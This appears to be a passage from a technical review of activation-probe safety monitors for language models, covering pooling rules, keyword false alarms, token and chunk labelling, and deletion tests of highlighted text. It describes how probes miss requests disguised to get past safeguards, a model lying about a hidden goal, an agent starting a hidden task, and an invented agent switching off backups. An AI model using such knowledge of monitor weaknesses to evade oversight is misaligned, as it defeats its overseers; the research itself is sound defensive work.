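Laboratory scientists and people trying to build a weapon use many of the same technical terms, so a monitor for biological and chemical weapons has to use other evidence to tell them apart. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) reports that activation probes often fail to make this distinction. A few terms with very high scores push a harmless conversation over the threshold and trigger a false alarm.

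Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on a substantial amount of harmless specialist text, but it still raised false alarms. They therefore blame the pooling rule as well as the data.

### How pooling favours a few terms

These probes score a conversation token by token while the language model is still writing. If a user names a toxin and then explains that it is a crossword answer, the explanation comes too late to lower the score at the toxin's name.

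Pooling makes this worse, because one term can decide the outcome under maximum or softmax pooling. Suppose a text has 100 windows of tokens, one with a score of 5 and the rest with 0. The mean is 0.05 and the maximum is 5. A softmax gives the high window 60% of the weight, for a pooled score of 3.0.

The pooling rule also affects what the probe learns. If the loss depends mostly on the highest-scoring window, a harmful training exchange changes the probe little once one of its windows scores high. The probe can easily produce such a window by giving a high score to the name of a pathogen that appears in most harmful exchanges. Training on harmless exchanges that contain the same name lowers its score, but the score stays somewhat elevated as long as the name is more common in harmful exchanges.

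### Averaging the eight highest windows

He and colleagues change the training objective in two ways. Like the earlier probe, theirs averages the token scores in a window of 16 tokens ending at each position. It then averages the K highest windows, usually with K = 8:

score = (1/K) Σ z̄ₜ, summed over the K highest windows

Here z̄ₜ is the average score in the window ending at token t. The second change penalizes harmless training exchanges whose window scores vary a lot, which discourages a sudden spike at a technical term. The penalty doesn't apply to harmful exchanges, because real harm can come in separate bursts, such as a request and a later elaboration. Applying it to them as well mostly made detection worse.

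The table gives results for biological weapons on three small language models. The measure is AUROC with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so probes score higher if they catch harm with few false alarms.

| Training objective | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss (earlier probe) | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| The same with the variance penalty | 69.0 | 63.2 | 72.8 |
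| Eight highest windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| The same with the variance penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 |

He and colleagues report catching 35.55% more harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 1%. The figure is apparently in percentage points, since they count their other gains that way. Most of this improvement would not have shown up in ordinary AUROC, which rose only from 0.974 to 0.982 on Llama 3.1. The gains were much smaller elsewhere. For chemical weapons, they were 1.7 to 2.8 points on the logarithmic measure. On Llama 3.1, that is about the size of the variation between training runs.

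Most of the biology gain comes from conversations where the harmful and harmless examples share a vocabulary. The figures in the table average two test sets. The first compares attacks with ordinary harmless chats, and the full method raised Gemma 2's score on it only from 94.2 to 95.2. The second contains both harmful and harmless biology conversations, and judging from the averages, the score on it rose from about 47 to 74. This fits the idea that the older probe was reacting to technical terms.

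The new rule may not work by spreading the evidence, as He and colleagues argue it does. They write that a harmful verdict now effectively needs at least eight windows with high scores, but those windows can all contain the same token, because a window ends at every token and neighbouring windows overlap almost completely. If one token scores 32 and all others score zero, each of the 16 windows that contain it scores 2, so the average of the eight highest windows equals the maximum.

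The gain may even come from concentrating the evidence in fewer windows. For example, a harmful exchange of 3,000 tokens, about the average in these tests, might have 16 windows that score 5 while the rest score 0. The older objective would put only 44% of its weight on those 16 windows, and the other 56% would train the probe to call ordinary text harmful. The new rule uses only the eight highest-scoring windows.

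Results for other pooling rules also suggest that concentration on a few tokens is not the whole problem. If it were, the mean should have scored highest, but on the biology conversations with Gemma 2 it scored 26.1, below attention pooling (32.1), plain softmax pooling (73.1) and the new method (74.0). On Llama 3.1, however, softmax pooling scored 15 points below the new method.

### What the token displays show

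He and colleagues also print token-level displays for eight conversations. In two of them, a novelist asks for names of invented diseases. The older probe raises a false alarm over "Neo-Ebola" and "brucillex syndrome", but the new probe does not. The new probe also correctly clears four passages of ordinary biology, including one about laboratory robots that handle liquids.

In the last two, users ask how to do well in a computer game about spreading a disease, and most of the probes wrongly flag them. The new method still performs poorly on long expert conversations full of technical terms. These can produce the same steady high scores as real planning, so requiring more consistent evidence doesn't help.

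A separate test used 448 plainly harmless prompts built around 64 alarming biological terms, in settings such as crossword clues, translations and rewritten emails. All the probes did worse on these than on the main biology tests. The new method beat the older one by 1.5 AUROC points on Llama 3.1 and 2.7 on Qwen3. The performance of a language model fine-tuned as a classifier dropped by a similar amount, so pooling probe scores can't be the only cause of alarms triggered by keywords.

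The remedy clearly improves detection, but there is no evidence yet that it improves localization. All eight displayed conversations are harmless, so they can show that the monitor flags fewer innocent words, but not that it flags the right words in a harmful conversation. The researchers didn't compare the scores with passages that people had marked. Their penalty also made scores vary less within harmful exchanges, which probably makes those heatmaps flatter.

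The smoothing in these displays can also mislead an analyst. Each token's displayed score is 10% its own score and 90% the previous token's displayed score. The token after a keyword keeps 90% of the keyword's effect, and the effect takes about seven tokens to fall by half. When several suspicious words come in a row, the colour is deepest at the end of the run, so an analyst should look to the left of the reddest word.

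### Evidence that the last token missed

Probes that read only one token can make the opposite error. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes on three small language models. Each probe read the activation at the end of the user's prompt. The probes caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests, but when the same requests were placed inside text meant to get past a model's safeguards, they caught 72% on Llama 3.1, 87% on Mistral and 64% on OLMo 3.

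The probes missed 696 of these disguised requests in total. In 279 of them, Doda could locate the original request within the prompt, and the same probe detected all 279 when it read the request's own tokens. The activations there contained the evidence, but by the last token it was no longer in a form the probe could detect.

Scoring every token and taking the highest score does not solve the problem. That rule flagged every disguised request, but it also flagged every harmless prompt from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. On Llama 3.1, these harmless prompts had an average top score of 0.998, compared with 0.229 at the last token. The 279 detections are therefore weaker evidence that the probe locates harm, since a probe that did so should give harmless text low scores. This probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores elsewhere may mean little.

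Doda had more success using the order of the activations. Doda used one statistical model of how activations typically change over a harmful prompt and another for harmless prompts, then compared how well each fitted a new prompt. This recovered 90% to 95% of the misses, with false alarms on 6% to 15% of XSTest. Each classification depends on the whole sequence, so it can't be traced to a single token.

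### When harmful examples are rare

Attention pooling could in principle learn to focus on the request instead of the last token, but it needs enough harmful examples. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos found that attention pooling did worse than a plain mean, but they trained on only 600 prompts per dataset. For three additional models, only 1.0% to 4.8% of replies on one dataset were unsafe, which would leave 6 to 29 harmful examples in 600 prompts.

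Bakker and Louizos blame the weak training signal the query gets from so few examples. The formula for that signal, (y − p) · aₜ · (vₜ − v̄), raises another concern. If 12 of the 600 replies are unsafe and the probe outputs 2% for every reply, the factor y − p sums to about 11.8 in absolute value for the 12 unsafe replies and the same for the 588 safe ones, so the query depends heavily on whatever those 12 replies have in common, which could be a topic or a turn of phrase.

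Balancing the classes helped attention pooling but not mean pooling, which has no query to learn. This supports their explanation. Even after balancing, attention pooling performed worse than mean pooling, and on one dataset the gap was largest for long replies.

The result is narrow, however, because these probes took as input each activation's distances to 600 reference examples, a format that lets engineers move a probe between language models. On ordinary activations, attention pooling did about as well as mean pooling. Rare positives could plausibly cause problems for a normal monitor's token weights, but this experiment doesn't show that they do.

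### Phrasing and framing

A probe can also pick up on the form of a request. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained last-token probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate.

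GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Neither version contained the dangerous word, so the probes must have been responding largely to the phrasing. They also responded to alarming words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest questions such as how to kill a Python process.

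The training data probably explains much of this. The harmless prompts came from general collections of instructions and the malicious ones from safety benchmarks, so a probe could separate them by style alone. These probes have no token weights, but an attention probe trained on the same data could easily learn to highlight "How to make a".

Deception probes have a similar problem with framing. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing probes for Llama-3.3-70B on text that was false or odd but not meant to fool anyone. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of sarcastic remarks, answers in a game of "wrong answers only", and lines an actor recites in rehearsal. Yet they flagged fewer than 36% of replies that translated or paraphrased someone else's lie.

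A paraphrased lie still makes the same false claim, so that claim can't be the probes' only cue. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes respond to role-play, to false information or to the topic of deception. They caution that other probes may behave differently.

Some of these alarms may be correct, depending on what the monitor is meant to detect. In the game, a model that calls the Eiffel Tower a trellis for dancing vines makes a false statement on purpose. Flagging that statement is a mistake if the monitor is meant to detect deceptive intent, but arguably correct if it is meant to detect knowing falsehoods.

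### When the words are the same

Surface cues can't account for everything that probes detect. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, using 163,016 labelled transcripts. In one test, two models both deny having a particular hidden goal, but researchers had trained only one of them to have it, so only that model is lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the probe separated the two sets of transcripts with an AUROC of 0.995.

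Both models give the same denial, so its wording cannot explain that result. The probe might conceivably be responding to how familiar the goal is to a model trained to pursue it, rather than to the lie. Either way, the cue is in the activations, and a reader could not find it in the highlighted text.

Even a keyword alarm does not necessarily depend on a word's spelling. He et al. taught a language model to read several letter ciphers, then applied their existing probe to enciphered text without retraining it. The probe's AUROC was about 0.6 before the model learned the ciphers and between 0.97 and 0.99 afterwards. Probes trained only on English worked almost as well in other languages. To find out whether a probe depends on the word "anthrax", an engineer should therefore also test synonyms and translations.

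*Telling FIBS* also gives an encouraging example of locating misbehaviour at the level of an agent's steps. After each step, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and the answer "No", then read the activations. In one displayed episode, the score crosses its threshold exactly where the agent starts a hidden task. Over 14 scenarios, the best probe separated steps after that point from earlier and honest steps with an AUROC of 0.987. But the location comes from repeating the question after every step, not from token weights. It also marks only when the misbehaviour began, not which later steps were part of it.

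### When a keyword is fair evidence

A dangerous word can be a good reason to suspect a conversation. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the name of a nerve agent appears in half of harmful conversations but only one in 1,000 harmless ones. A conversation containing the name then has about a 5% chance of being harmful, nearly 500 times the usual rate, so it is reasonable for a monitor to pass it to a more careful classifier.

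Half the harmless conversations on a service for toxicologists might contain the name too. The name would then be no evidence of harm, but the probe would still give it the same score. So whether a keyword is a shortcut depends partly on who is using the system.

Even when a word that names something harmful is good evidence, it may not be where the harm is. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows a harmless reply in which a newly trained probe gives its highest scores to the token "bomb". The paper treats this as good news because the harmful concept was still detectable after the language model had been trained against probes. But the same highlight would mislead an analyst looking for misbehaviour. Lists of high-scoring tokens, such as the one in *LLM Safety From Within*, are ambiguous in the same way because they leave out the surrounding text.

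An engineer can test whether a monitor responds to a word or to the purpose behind it by keeping the word and changing the purpose, as the crossword clues do. If the score stays high, the monitor is responding to the word. The engineer can also keep the purpose and describe the agent without naming it. If the score drops sharply, the monitor depended on the name.

Researchers can apply the same idea to training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio trained probes to detect sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agrees with a true claim. A probe that had learned to detect only agreement would misclassify those examples.

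### Checking highlights against people and deletions

Most evidence about which words safety monitors rely on comes from changing whole prompts and seeing how the monitor's score changes. Nobody appears to have published a randomization or deletion test of a safety monitor's token weights, or a comparison of those weights with passages that people marked as harmful.

The closest work, *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026), introduces a different kind of system, MTAG-Probe, which reads the text of a conversation and marks the user's words that led to an unsafe reply. Two people independently marked the evidence in 182 unsafe conversations. In a second test on another dataset, the researchers deleted up to 15% of the user's words and checked whether the verdict of Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, changed from unsafe to safe.

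| How the words were chosen | Matched evidence that both people marked | Llama Guard verdicts changed by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 99.1% | 50.6% |
| At random | 34.8% | 17.7% |
| By suspicious vocabulary | 18.8% | 7.2% |

Suspicious words did worse than random ones on both tests. In these conversations, the harm often builds over several turns, and the requests that matter can use ordinary language. An analyst who skims a flagged conversation for alarming words could do worse than one who reads passages at random. But Llama Guard reads text rather than another model's activations, so its verdicts may depend less on vocabulary than a probe's do.

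MTAG-Probe's marks come from a part of the system trained on labelled evidence, so we can't draw conclusions about ordinary pooling weights from its success. Choosing a monitor by accuracy can also be risky, because some versions of MTAG-Probe were better at detecting unsafe conversations, yet deleting the words they marked was substantially less effective.

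## Can a monitor be trained to point at the right place?

Most monitors, unlike MTAG-Probe, are trained without labelled evidence. Averaging several high-scoring windows, as He and colleagues did, or averaging 20 models can make a monitor's scores steadier, but neither adds information about where the harm is. An engineer who wants better highlights can label smaller pieces of text or build the monitor so that its highlights have to match the text it uses.

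### Labelling the false tokens

*Try training token-level probes*, a write-up of a short research sprint, takes the most direct approach. Its author wanted a probe that would give high scores only on lies, because the scores of existing deception probes tend to fluctuate across the whole text.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote roughly 500 questions, each with a true and a false answer. In one pair, the answers differed only in whether they named Paris or London as the capital of France. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then marked the false tokens in some of the false answers. The author trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, with marked tokens labeled 1 and all others labeled 0.

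On new examples of the same kind, the probe mostly highlighted only the word that made the answer false, although it failed on the examples about Warsaw and Sofia. A probe trained on average activations did much worse. Its highest-scoring token was the same in the true and false answers, so that token was not the word that differed between them.

Token labels even helped classify whole statements. The token-level probe did this better than the mean probe, although it learned from 114 statements and the mean probe from more than 600. This may be because each labelled statement provides many labelled tokens, but the probes also had different test sets, so luck may have played a part.

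The labels were a weak point. Haiku found nothing false in around 30% of the roughly 150 false answers it was given. The author discarded those, along with about another 10% in which Haiku had skipped tokens. An engineer should check a language model's labels carefully before using them for conversations about malware, since Haiku missed this many falsehoods in simple trivia.

The probe also did not transfer reliably to statements in a different format. Some tokens are errors only because of what follows them. In "The human heart has two chambers", the word "two" is an error, but it would have been correct if the next word were "atria". The activation at "two" cannot contain the next word, so a probe that reads only that activation cannot detect the error.

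### Fabricated names and dates

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) labeled tokens in long answers from models as large as Llama-3.3-70B. They looked for fabricated entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear start and end in the text. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each entity and recorded whether it found support.

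Even an entity can be wider than the error in it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the "02" is wrong. The researchers therefore trained the probe with a loss in two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) · (token losses) + ω · (span losses)

The token losses compare every token's score with its label, while the span losses use only the highest score in each labelled span. As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the span losses replace the token losses. By the end, a fabricated span needs only one high-scoring token for a low loss, while a supported span needs low scores throughout. This is the standard MIL assumption again, with each span as a bag of a few tokens.

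On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 when the researchers also trained small additions to the language model. Semantic entropy, which samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. With a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities, the better probe caught 72% of the fabricated ones, which Obeso and colleagues consider too few for deployment.

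These figures measure only part of localization. The researchers scored the probe only on the entities that Claude had labelled, so it had to separate fabricated entities from real ones but was not penalized for high scores on the words between entities.

They also audited the labels by planting known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 entities were fabricated, Claude would flag 161 of them along with 126 of the 800 real ones, so 44% of its "fabricated" labels would be wrong.

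Random labeling mistakes partly cancel out in training, but systematic ones do not. Obeso and colleagues count an entity as hallucinated if Claude found too little information to decide. If that happens mostly with obscure people, the probe may learn to flag real people for being obscure.

Many false statements contain no fabricated entity. For example, a sentence can name a real chemist and a real prize that the chemist never won. In such cases Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase or clause, because no single entity was wrong. Finer labels do not help when the error cannot be narrowed to a smaller part of the sentence.

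### Labelling chunks of an agent's work

Reflection AI, which develops language models, used larger units. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes its Iris Cyber Probe, which reads the activations of the company's model Beam to detect help with cyberattacks. The probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 trained parameters, and it updates a running memory at every token. Its training data contains 52,387 traces (complete records of agent sessions), divided into chunks that each cover one request, action or explanation. About a million chunks have labels.

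The researchers preferred labeling chunks to labeling tokens because token labels could penalize early alarms. An agent often reasons about a command before running it. If only the command were labeled harmful, training would penalize the probe for reacting to the reasoning, which is when an alarm is most useful. A chunk can include both the reasoning and the command under one label.

The chunks are still fairly coarse. The training data has about 2,000 tokens per labelled chunk, though some are outside the chunks. Within a chunk, the loss gives the most weight to the tokens that already score highest, as in the Anthropic probe. The probe therefore learns from the labels which chunk is harmful, but not which words in the chunk matter.

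The researchers set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation traces. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful test chunks, and Kimi K3, a language model that reads the text, detected 72.7%. Part of that gap exists because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks, 10.8% compared with Kimi K3's 7.2%. But the probe also did better across a range of thresholds. Its AUROC for false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5, was 0.884, compared with 0.781 for Kimi K3.

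The lead did not extend to single cybersecurity requests outside an agent session. There, the text monitors did better at low false-positive rates.

### What chunk labels changed

Alfano and colleagues also trained pairs of recurrent probes that differed only in their labels. One probe in each pair learned from chunk labels and the other from a single label per trace. The table shows one pair, scored with the same rescaled AUROC.

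| Training labels | Harmful requests | Harmful assistance | Whole traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.943 |
| One per trace | 0.654 | 0.624 | 0.960 |

The probe trained on trace labels was slightly better than the other probe at recognizing harmful traces, but much worse at finding the harmful chunks in them. This held at all three learning rates tested. It is the most direct evidence so far that a safety monitor can be good at detection without being good at localization. An engineer who chose between these two probes by their accuracy on whole traces would pick the one that is worse at locating the harm.

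The design of the probe mattered too. All the probes in the next table learned from chunk labels.

| Monitor | Chunks | Whole traces |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent probe | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Probe in which each token attends to all earlier ones | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| Probe that scores each token by itself | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Attention pooling | 0.786 | 0.930 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.781 | 0.910 |

Attention pooling was the worst probe at finding harmful chunks, probably because its score at any point is a weighted average over all the tokens so far, so earlier harmful tokens keep raising it. Suppose the tokens of a harmful request each have a value of 4, and their exp(q·hₜ) terms add up to 100. The model then refuses in 50 tokens that each have a value of −2 and a term of 1. At the end of the refusal the score is (400 − 100)/150 = 2, which still looks harmful. A recurrent probe can learn to lower its score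 when the model refuses.

The results on single requests fit this explanation. With no earlier text to linger, attention pooling did about as well as the recurrent probe.

These are scores at successive points in a session, not token weights, so they don't show whether chunk labels would improve a heatmap of the weights.

### Whose judgement the labels contain

A language model wrote all of Reflection AI's labels. It chose the chunk boundaries, then answered a fixed series of questions about the company's policy on cyber misuse. When an answer was uncertain, it moved on to more specific questions or followed both branches, and it left the chunk unlabelled if the branches ended in different verdicts. This procedure is more careful than asking once whether a chunk is harmful. Still, it left only 99 of about 117,000 test chunks unlabelled, which seems very few for a subject where legitimate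 security work and attacks look so similar.

The test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that procedure, including any mistakes it makes consistently.

The probe flagged 21.0% of the harmless-labelled chunks in harmful traces, but only 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless traces. Harmful content nearby may have caused some of these flags. But when the researchers read flagged chunks of this kind, many appeared to contain harmful content that the labeller had missed. The probe may be more accurate than its labels in places, and a test that uses the same labels will count its correct flags there as errors.

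The timing of the first alarm is also hard to judge. The alarm came in the first chunk labelled harmful in 56% of harmful traces, later in 28%, and never in 6%. In the remaining 10% it came earlier, which could be a false alarm or an early detection.

More labels of the same kind would probably help, since detection was still improving at a million chunks. The source of the traces also mattered. A probe trained only on synthetic attacks scored 0.698 on traces from real deployments and outside vendors, while one trained on a similar number of chunks from mixed sources scored 0.836.

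### Finding informative tokens without labelling them

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, have a probe produce its own token labels. They classify short statements as true, false or neither, where "neither" covers statements about invented places, drugs and words. For each class, training has three steps:

1. They fit a linear classifier under the standard MIL assumption, treating statements in the class as positive bags and all others as negative ones.
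2. They score every token in the statements that belong to the class. The highest-scoring fraction become positive examples and all other tokens become negative ones.
3. They train an ordinary linear classifier on these token labels.

In the second step, only tokens from the part of a statement that completes the claim can become positive. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", that part is "Latvia", because nothing is true or false until then. The researchers could apply this rule because their statements were simple and they knew where each claim was completed. The rule provides much of the information that token labels would have provided.

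The researchers tested the method on 16 language models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained on the last token lost accuracy when the researchers scored every token and used the highest score. The new probe did about equally well either way, so irrelevant tokens seldom caused errors. It also transferred better to new topics.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also pushed the language models' activations along the direction that the probe associates with truth. This changed the probability of the correct ending more than that of a random ending. The standardized effect was 0.439, compared with 0.155 for a common simpler probe. The models' output apparently depends on something related to that direction.

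The method would be riskier for conversations, because nobody knows in advance which part of a conversation can contain the harm or what fraction of tokens to treat as positive. Training could also reinforce the probe's mistakes. If the first step picks up one careless agent's exclamation marks, the second step labels them as positive examples, and the third trains a probe to detect exclamation marks more precisely.

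### Scores that are sums by design

Labels train a monitor to react in the right place. A different approach is to restrict the monitor's design so that every item has an exact share of the score. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, do this for pathology slides by changing the order of two operations. Write f for the classifier that follows attention. The usual model pools the items and then classifies the result, while the additive model classifies each weighted item and adds up the results:

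pooled: s = f(Σₜ aₜhₜ)

additive: s = Σₜ f(aₜhₜ)

Suppose each weighted item is a single number, and f returns 0 for inputs up to 1 and the excess over 1 for larger inputs. The pooled model applies f to the sum, so two items of 0.8 each give f(1.6) = 0.6. Either item alone would score 0, so there is no unique way to divide the 0.6 between them. The additive model applies f to each item separately and gives 0 + 0 = 0. Its score can be divided exactly between the items, but only because it cannot depend on their combination through f.

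If f is linear, the two formulas are the same:

w · Σₜ aₜhₜ = Σₜ aₜ(w·hₜ) = Σₜ aₜvₜ

A linear attention probe is therefore additive, apart from its constant bias, and each token's term is its contribution. The probe stays additive with extra heads or with a network that processes each token separately before pooling. It stops being additive with a nonlinear network after pooling or a recurrent memory like the one in the Iris Cyber Probe.

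Javed and colleagues found that the restriction did not consistently reduce accuracy. On CAMELYON16, it raised accuracy from 0.773 to 0.830, and on a lung cancer task it made almost no difference (0.883 and 0.886). They suspect that a more restricted model overfits less on small datasets.

They then took one additive model and compared heatmaps of its attention weights and its contributions with a pathologist's outlines of the tumour. They measured the match by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect heatmap scores 1 and a random one scores about the fraction of patches that contain tumour. The contributions scored higher than the weights, 0.42 against 0.36, but both heatmaps made many mistakes.

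A better encoder may matter far more. Chraki and colleagues used vectors from UNI, an encoder trained on pathology images, whereas Javed and colleagues had used a small network pretrained on everyday photographs. With UNI, on the same collection of slides, plain attention weights scored 0.932 on this kind of measure and an additive model 0.934. The experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that an engineer whose probe highlights tokens poorly should try other layers of the language model before redesigning the probe.

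Javed and colleagues also argue that each term is proportional to the item's Shapley value, which is its average effect over every possible order of adding items to the bag. This requires the attention weights to stay fixed as items are added or removed, but softmax weights change. In the earlier four-token example, "Done" contributed +0.06, yet deleting it raised the score by 0.99.

An additive model can learn the same shortcuts as any other model. One such model classified a healthy lymph node as cancerous because of its germinal centres, which are normal clusters of immune cells. Another misclassified adrenal gland as a type of kidney cancer. The contribution heatmaps made both errors easy to diagnose, but correcting them would take different training data.

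### Training a model to depend on its highlights

Three pathology methods from 2026 keep the slide labels unchanged and add terms to the training objective. These terms are meant to make the model highlight regions that matter to its prediction.

CAR-MIL, the method of Chraki and colleagues, adds a second attention module that feeds the same classifier. One added loss trains the second module to produce a lower score for the correct class than the first module does. Another keeps the two modules' attention scores close together. The second module should therefore shift attention only where doing so lowers the correct class's score, towards items that count against the label.

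On the bags of digits described earlier, scoring each item alone in an ordinary attention model achieved much of CAR-MIL's gain. This method reached 87.7 on the four-class task, compared with 89.7 for CAR-MIL. The gap was wider (78.5 and 84.6) on the task with pairs of consecutive digits, where an item's meaning depends on the others in the bag.

Accuracy on real slides generally stayed the same or rose a little, with the biggest gains on the hardest tasks. The method has two versions, which measure the distance between the two modules differently, and neither was best on every task. One raised the match with tumour outlines on CAMELYON16 from 93.2 to 94.8. The other lowered it to 91.7 but was more accurate at predicting a gene mutation and classifying breast tissue.

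In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) aim to select patches that are enough for the prediction by themselves and whose removal would damage it. Their method attaches to an existing model and gives each patch a gate between 0 and 1. One loss penalizes an average gate above 0.05. Another ties the gates to written descriptions of relevant tissue, such as "mitotic activity". A pathology model that handles both images and text matches these descriptions to patches.

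Li and Su measured how the benchmark score changed when they kept or removed the selected patches, averaging over nine datasets and nine kinds of model.

| Patches selected by | Only these kept | These removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Highest attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Highest gradient | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

Average classification F1 also rose, by 0.024. When Li and Su added the components one at a time on a breast tissue dataset, the 5% budget accounted for most of the damage caused by removing the highlighted regions. That makes sense, because a model that must decide from 5% of the slide comes to depend on that 5%. So part of the improvement in the highlights came from the model changing to rely on them.

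The two requirements can also conflict. In 73% of the slides in one validation set, Li and Su found at least two separate groups of patches that were each enough to preserve an ordinary attention model's prediction. No single group was necessary in those slides, because another was enough on its own. A conversation with two separate requests for malware has the same structure, and a monitor trained to highlight as little as possible might show the analyst only one request.

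*ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026) turns both requirements into losses. A selector splits the slide into patches to keep and patches to drop. The correct class must get a high probability from the kept patches and a low probability from the dropped ones. Two more losses favour small selections and patches that are close together. On a lung cancer task, about 8 of roughly 6,000 patches were enough for 90% confidence, and the AUROC rose from 0.969 to 0.983.

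Jung and colleagues' model needs impressively few patches, but they do not report how many an ordinary model would need. They say the measure requires a selector, though they could have ranked an ordinary model's patches by attention for comparison. They also judged by eye whether the selected patches showed relevant tissue. Their training seems fragile too, because the selector kept about 85% or more of the slide when they removed the loss for sufficiency, exclusion or closeness.

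### Labels or built-in explanations

A last-token probe would pass nearly all the tests in the second approach. Its score is a sum with a single term, which comes from the last token. Keeping only that token's activation preserves the verdict, and removing it leaves the probe with no input. The explanation is perfectly faithful, but it always highlights the last token, wherever the harm is.

In ReaMIL, a small set of sufficient patches has to contain the visible evidence, because patch vectors do not mix context. A token's activation can include context from other tokens, so a monitor's selector trained with ReaMIL's losses might well learn to choose a full stop whose activation sums up the whole conversation. That choice would satisfy every loss but give the analyst very little information about where the problem is.

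These methods do not remove shortcuts either. In the exclamation-mark monitor, the mark after "Done" could contribute the most and be both sufficient and necessary for an alarm.

Chunk labels would discourage that shortcut, because the careless agent also uses exclamation marks in harmless parts of its transcripts, and those parts would become examples of what not to flag. Chunk labels would not help with a feature that appears only in harmful chunks, such as a phrase the attackers in the training data always use. If the labeller marks every mention of a password as suspicious, the probe will learn to flag those mentions too.

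The approaches can be combined, with some loss of performance. Reflection AI's attention-pooling probe was additive and had chunk labels, but it was poor at finding harmful chunks. A probe that scores each token using only that token's activation did better. It scored 0.835 on chunks, against 0.884 for the recurrent probe, whose memory makes an alarm harder to trace. A company could use the recurrent probe to raise alarms and the simpler one to colour the text, provided it tells analysts that the colours come from a different monitor.

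## How should a flagged passage be tested before anyone relies on it?

With any monitor, a red passage is only a guess about why the score is high and where the problem is. An engineer can check whether the passage explains the score by deleting it, scoring it alone and rewriting the text around it. To check whether the problem is in that passage, a person has to read the conversation, and the colours can influence that reading.

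### Two ways to delete a passage

This version of the backup example puts the agent's reply at the end of a long session. The numbers below are invented, for a linear attention probe with zero bias that raises an alarm at any score above 1.

| Part of the transcript | Total weight | Average value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before the reply | 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.15 |
| "Done! I removed the duplicates." | 0.05 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
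| "I also switched off the nightly backup," | 0.50 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| "because it kept restoring them." | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.90 |

The score is 1.90, and the clause about switching off the backup is the reddest.

In a pooling deletion, the engineer leaves the conversation unchanged but drops the clause's activations from the weighted average. The remaining contributions total 0.70 and the remaining weights total 0.50, so the score falls to 0.70/0.50 = 1.40 and the alarm stays on. This test takes very little compute because it reuses stored activations, but it shows only how much the score depended on the activations at those positions.

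In a text deletion, the engineer removes the words and runs the language model again, which also changes every later activation. If the score is now −0.80, the words mattered after all, probably through their effect on the activations in the next clause. A pooling deletion of both clauses supports this, because it leaves a score of −0.20/0.20 = −1.0.

The edited reply, though, now reads "I removed the duplicates. because it kept restoring them", which is ungrammatical, and "it" refers to nothing. A replacement avoids this problem: "I also checked the nightly backup, because it kept restoring them." If that version also scores below zero, bad grammar doesn't explain the score.

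The two deletions can combine in four ways.

| Pooling deletion | Text deletion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm stops | Alarm stops | The probe read the evidence at the passage, and the evidence depended on its words |
| Alarm stays | Alarm stops | The words mattered, but the probe could read their effect at later tokens |
| Alarm stops | Alarm stays | The probe read evidence at the passage that came from earlier text, and found it at another token after the edit |
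| Alarm stays | Alarm stays | Neither deletion stops the alarm, so the passage is irrelevant or something else is enough without it |

A full stop highlighted in red could produce the third result if it summarizes the whole conversation. The patch-removal scores from pathology correspond only to the pooling deletion, so a good score can't rule out the third result.

### Random passages as a baseline

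Deleting almost any passage from a conversation disturbs it a little. To measure this effect, the engineer can delete 100 random passages of the same length as the flagged clause, one at a time, and rerun the language model after each deletion. Deleting the flagged clause lowered the score by 2.70. If only one of the random deletions lowers it that far, disturbance alone is a poor explanation for the drop, but if 30 of them do, the score is sensitive to deletions in general.

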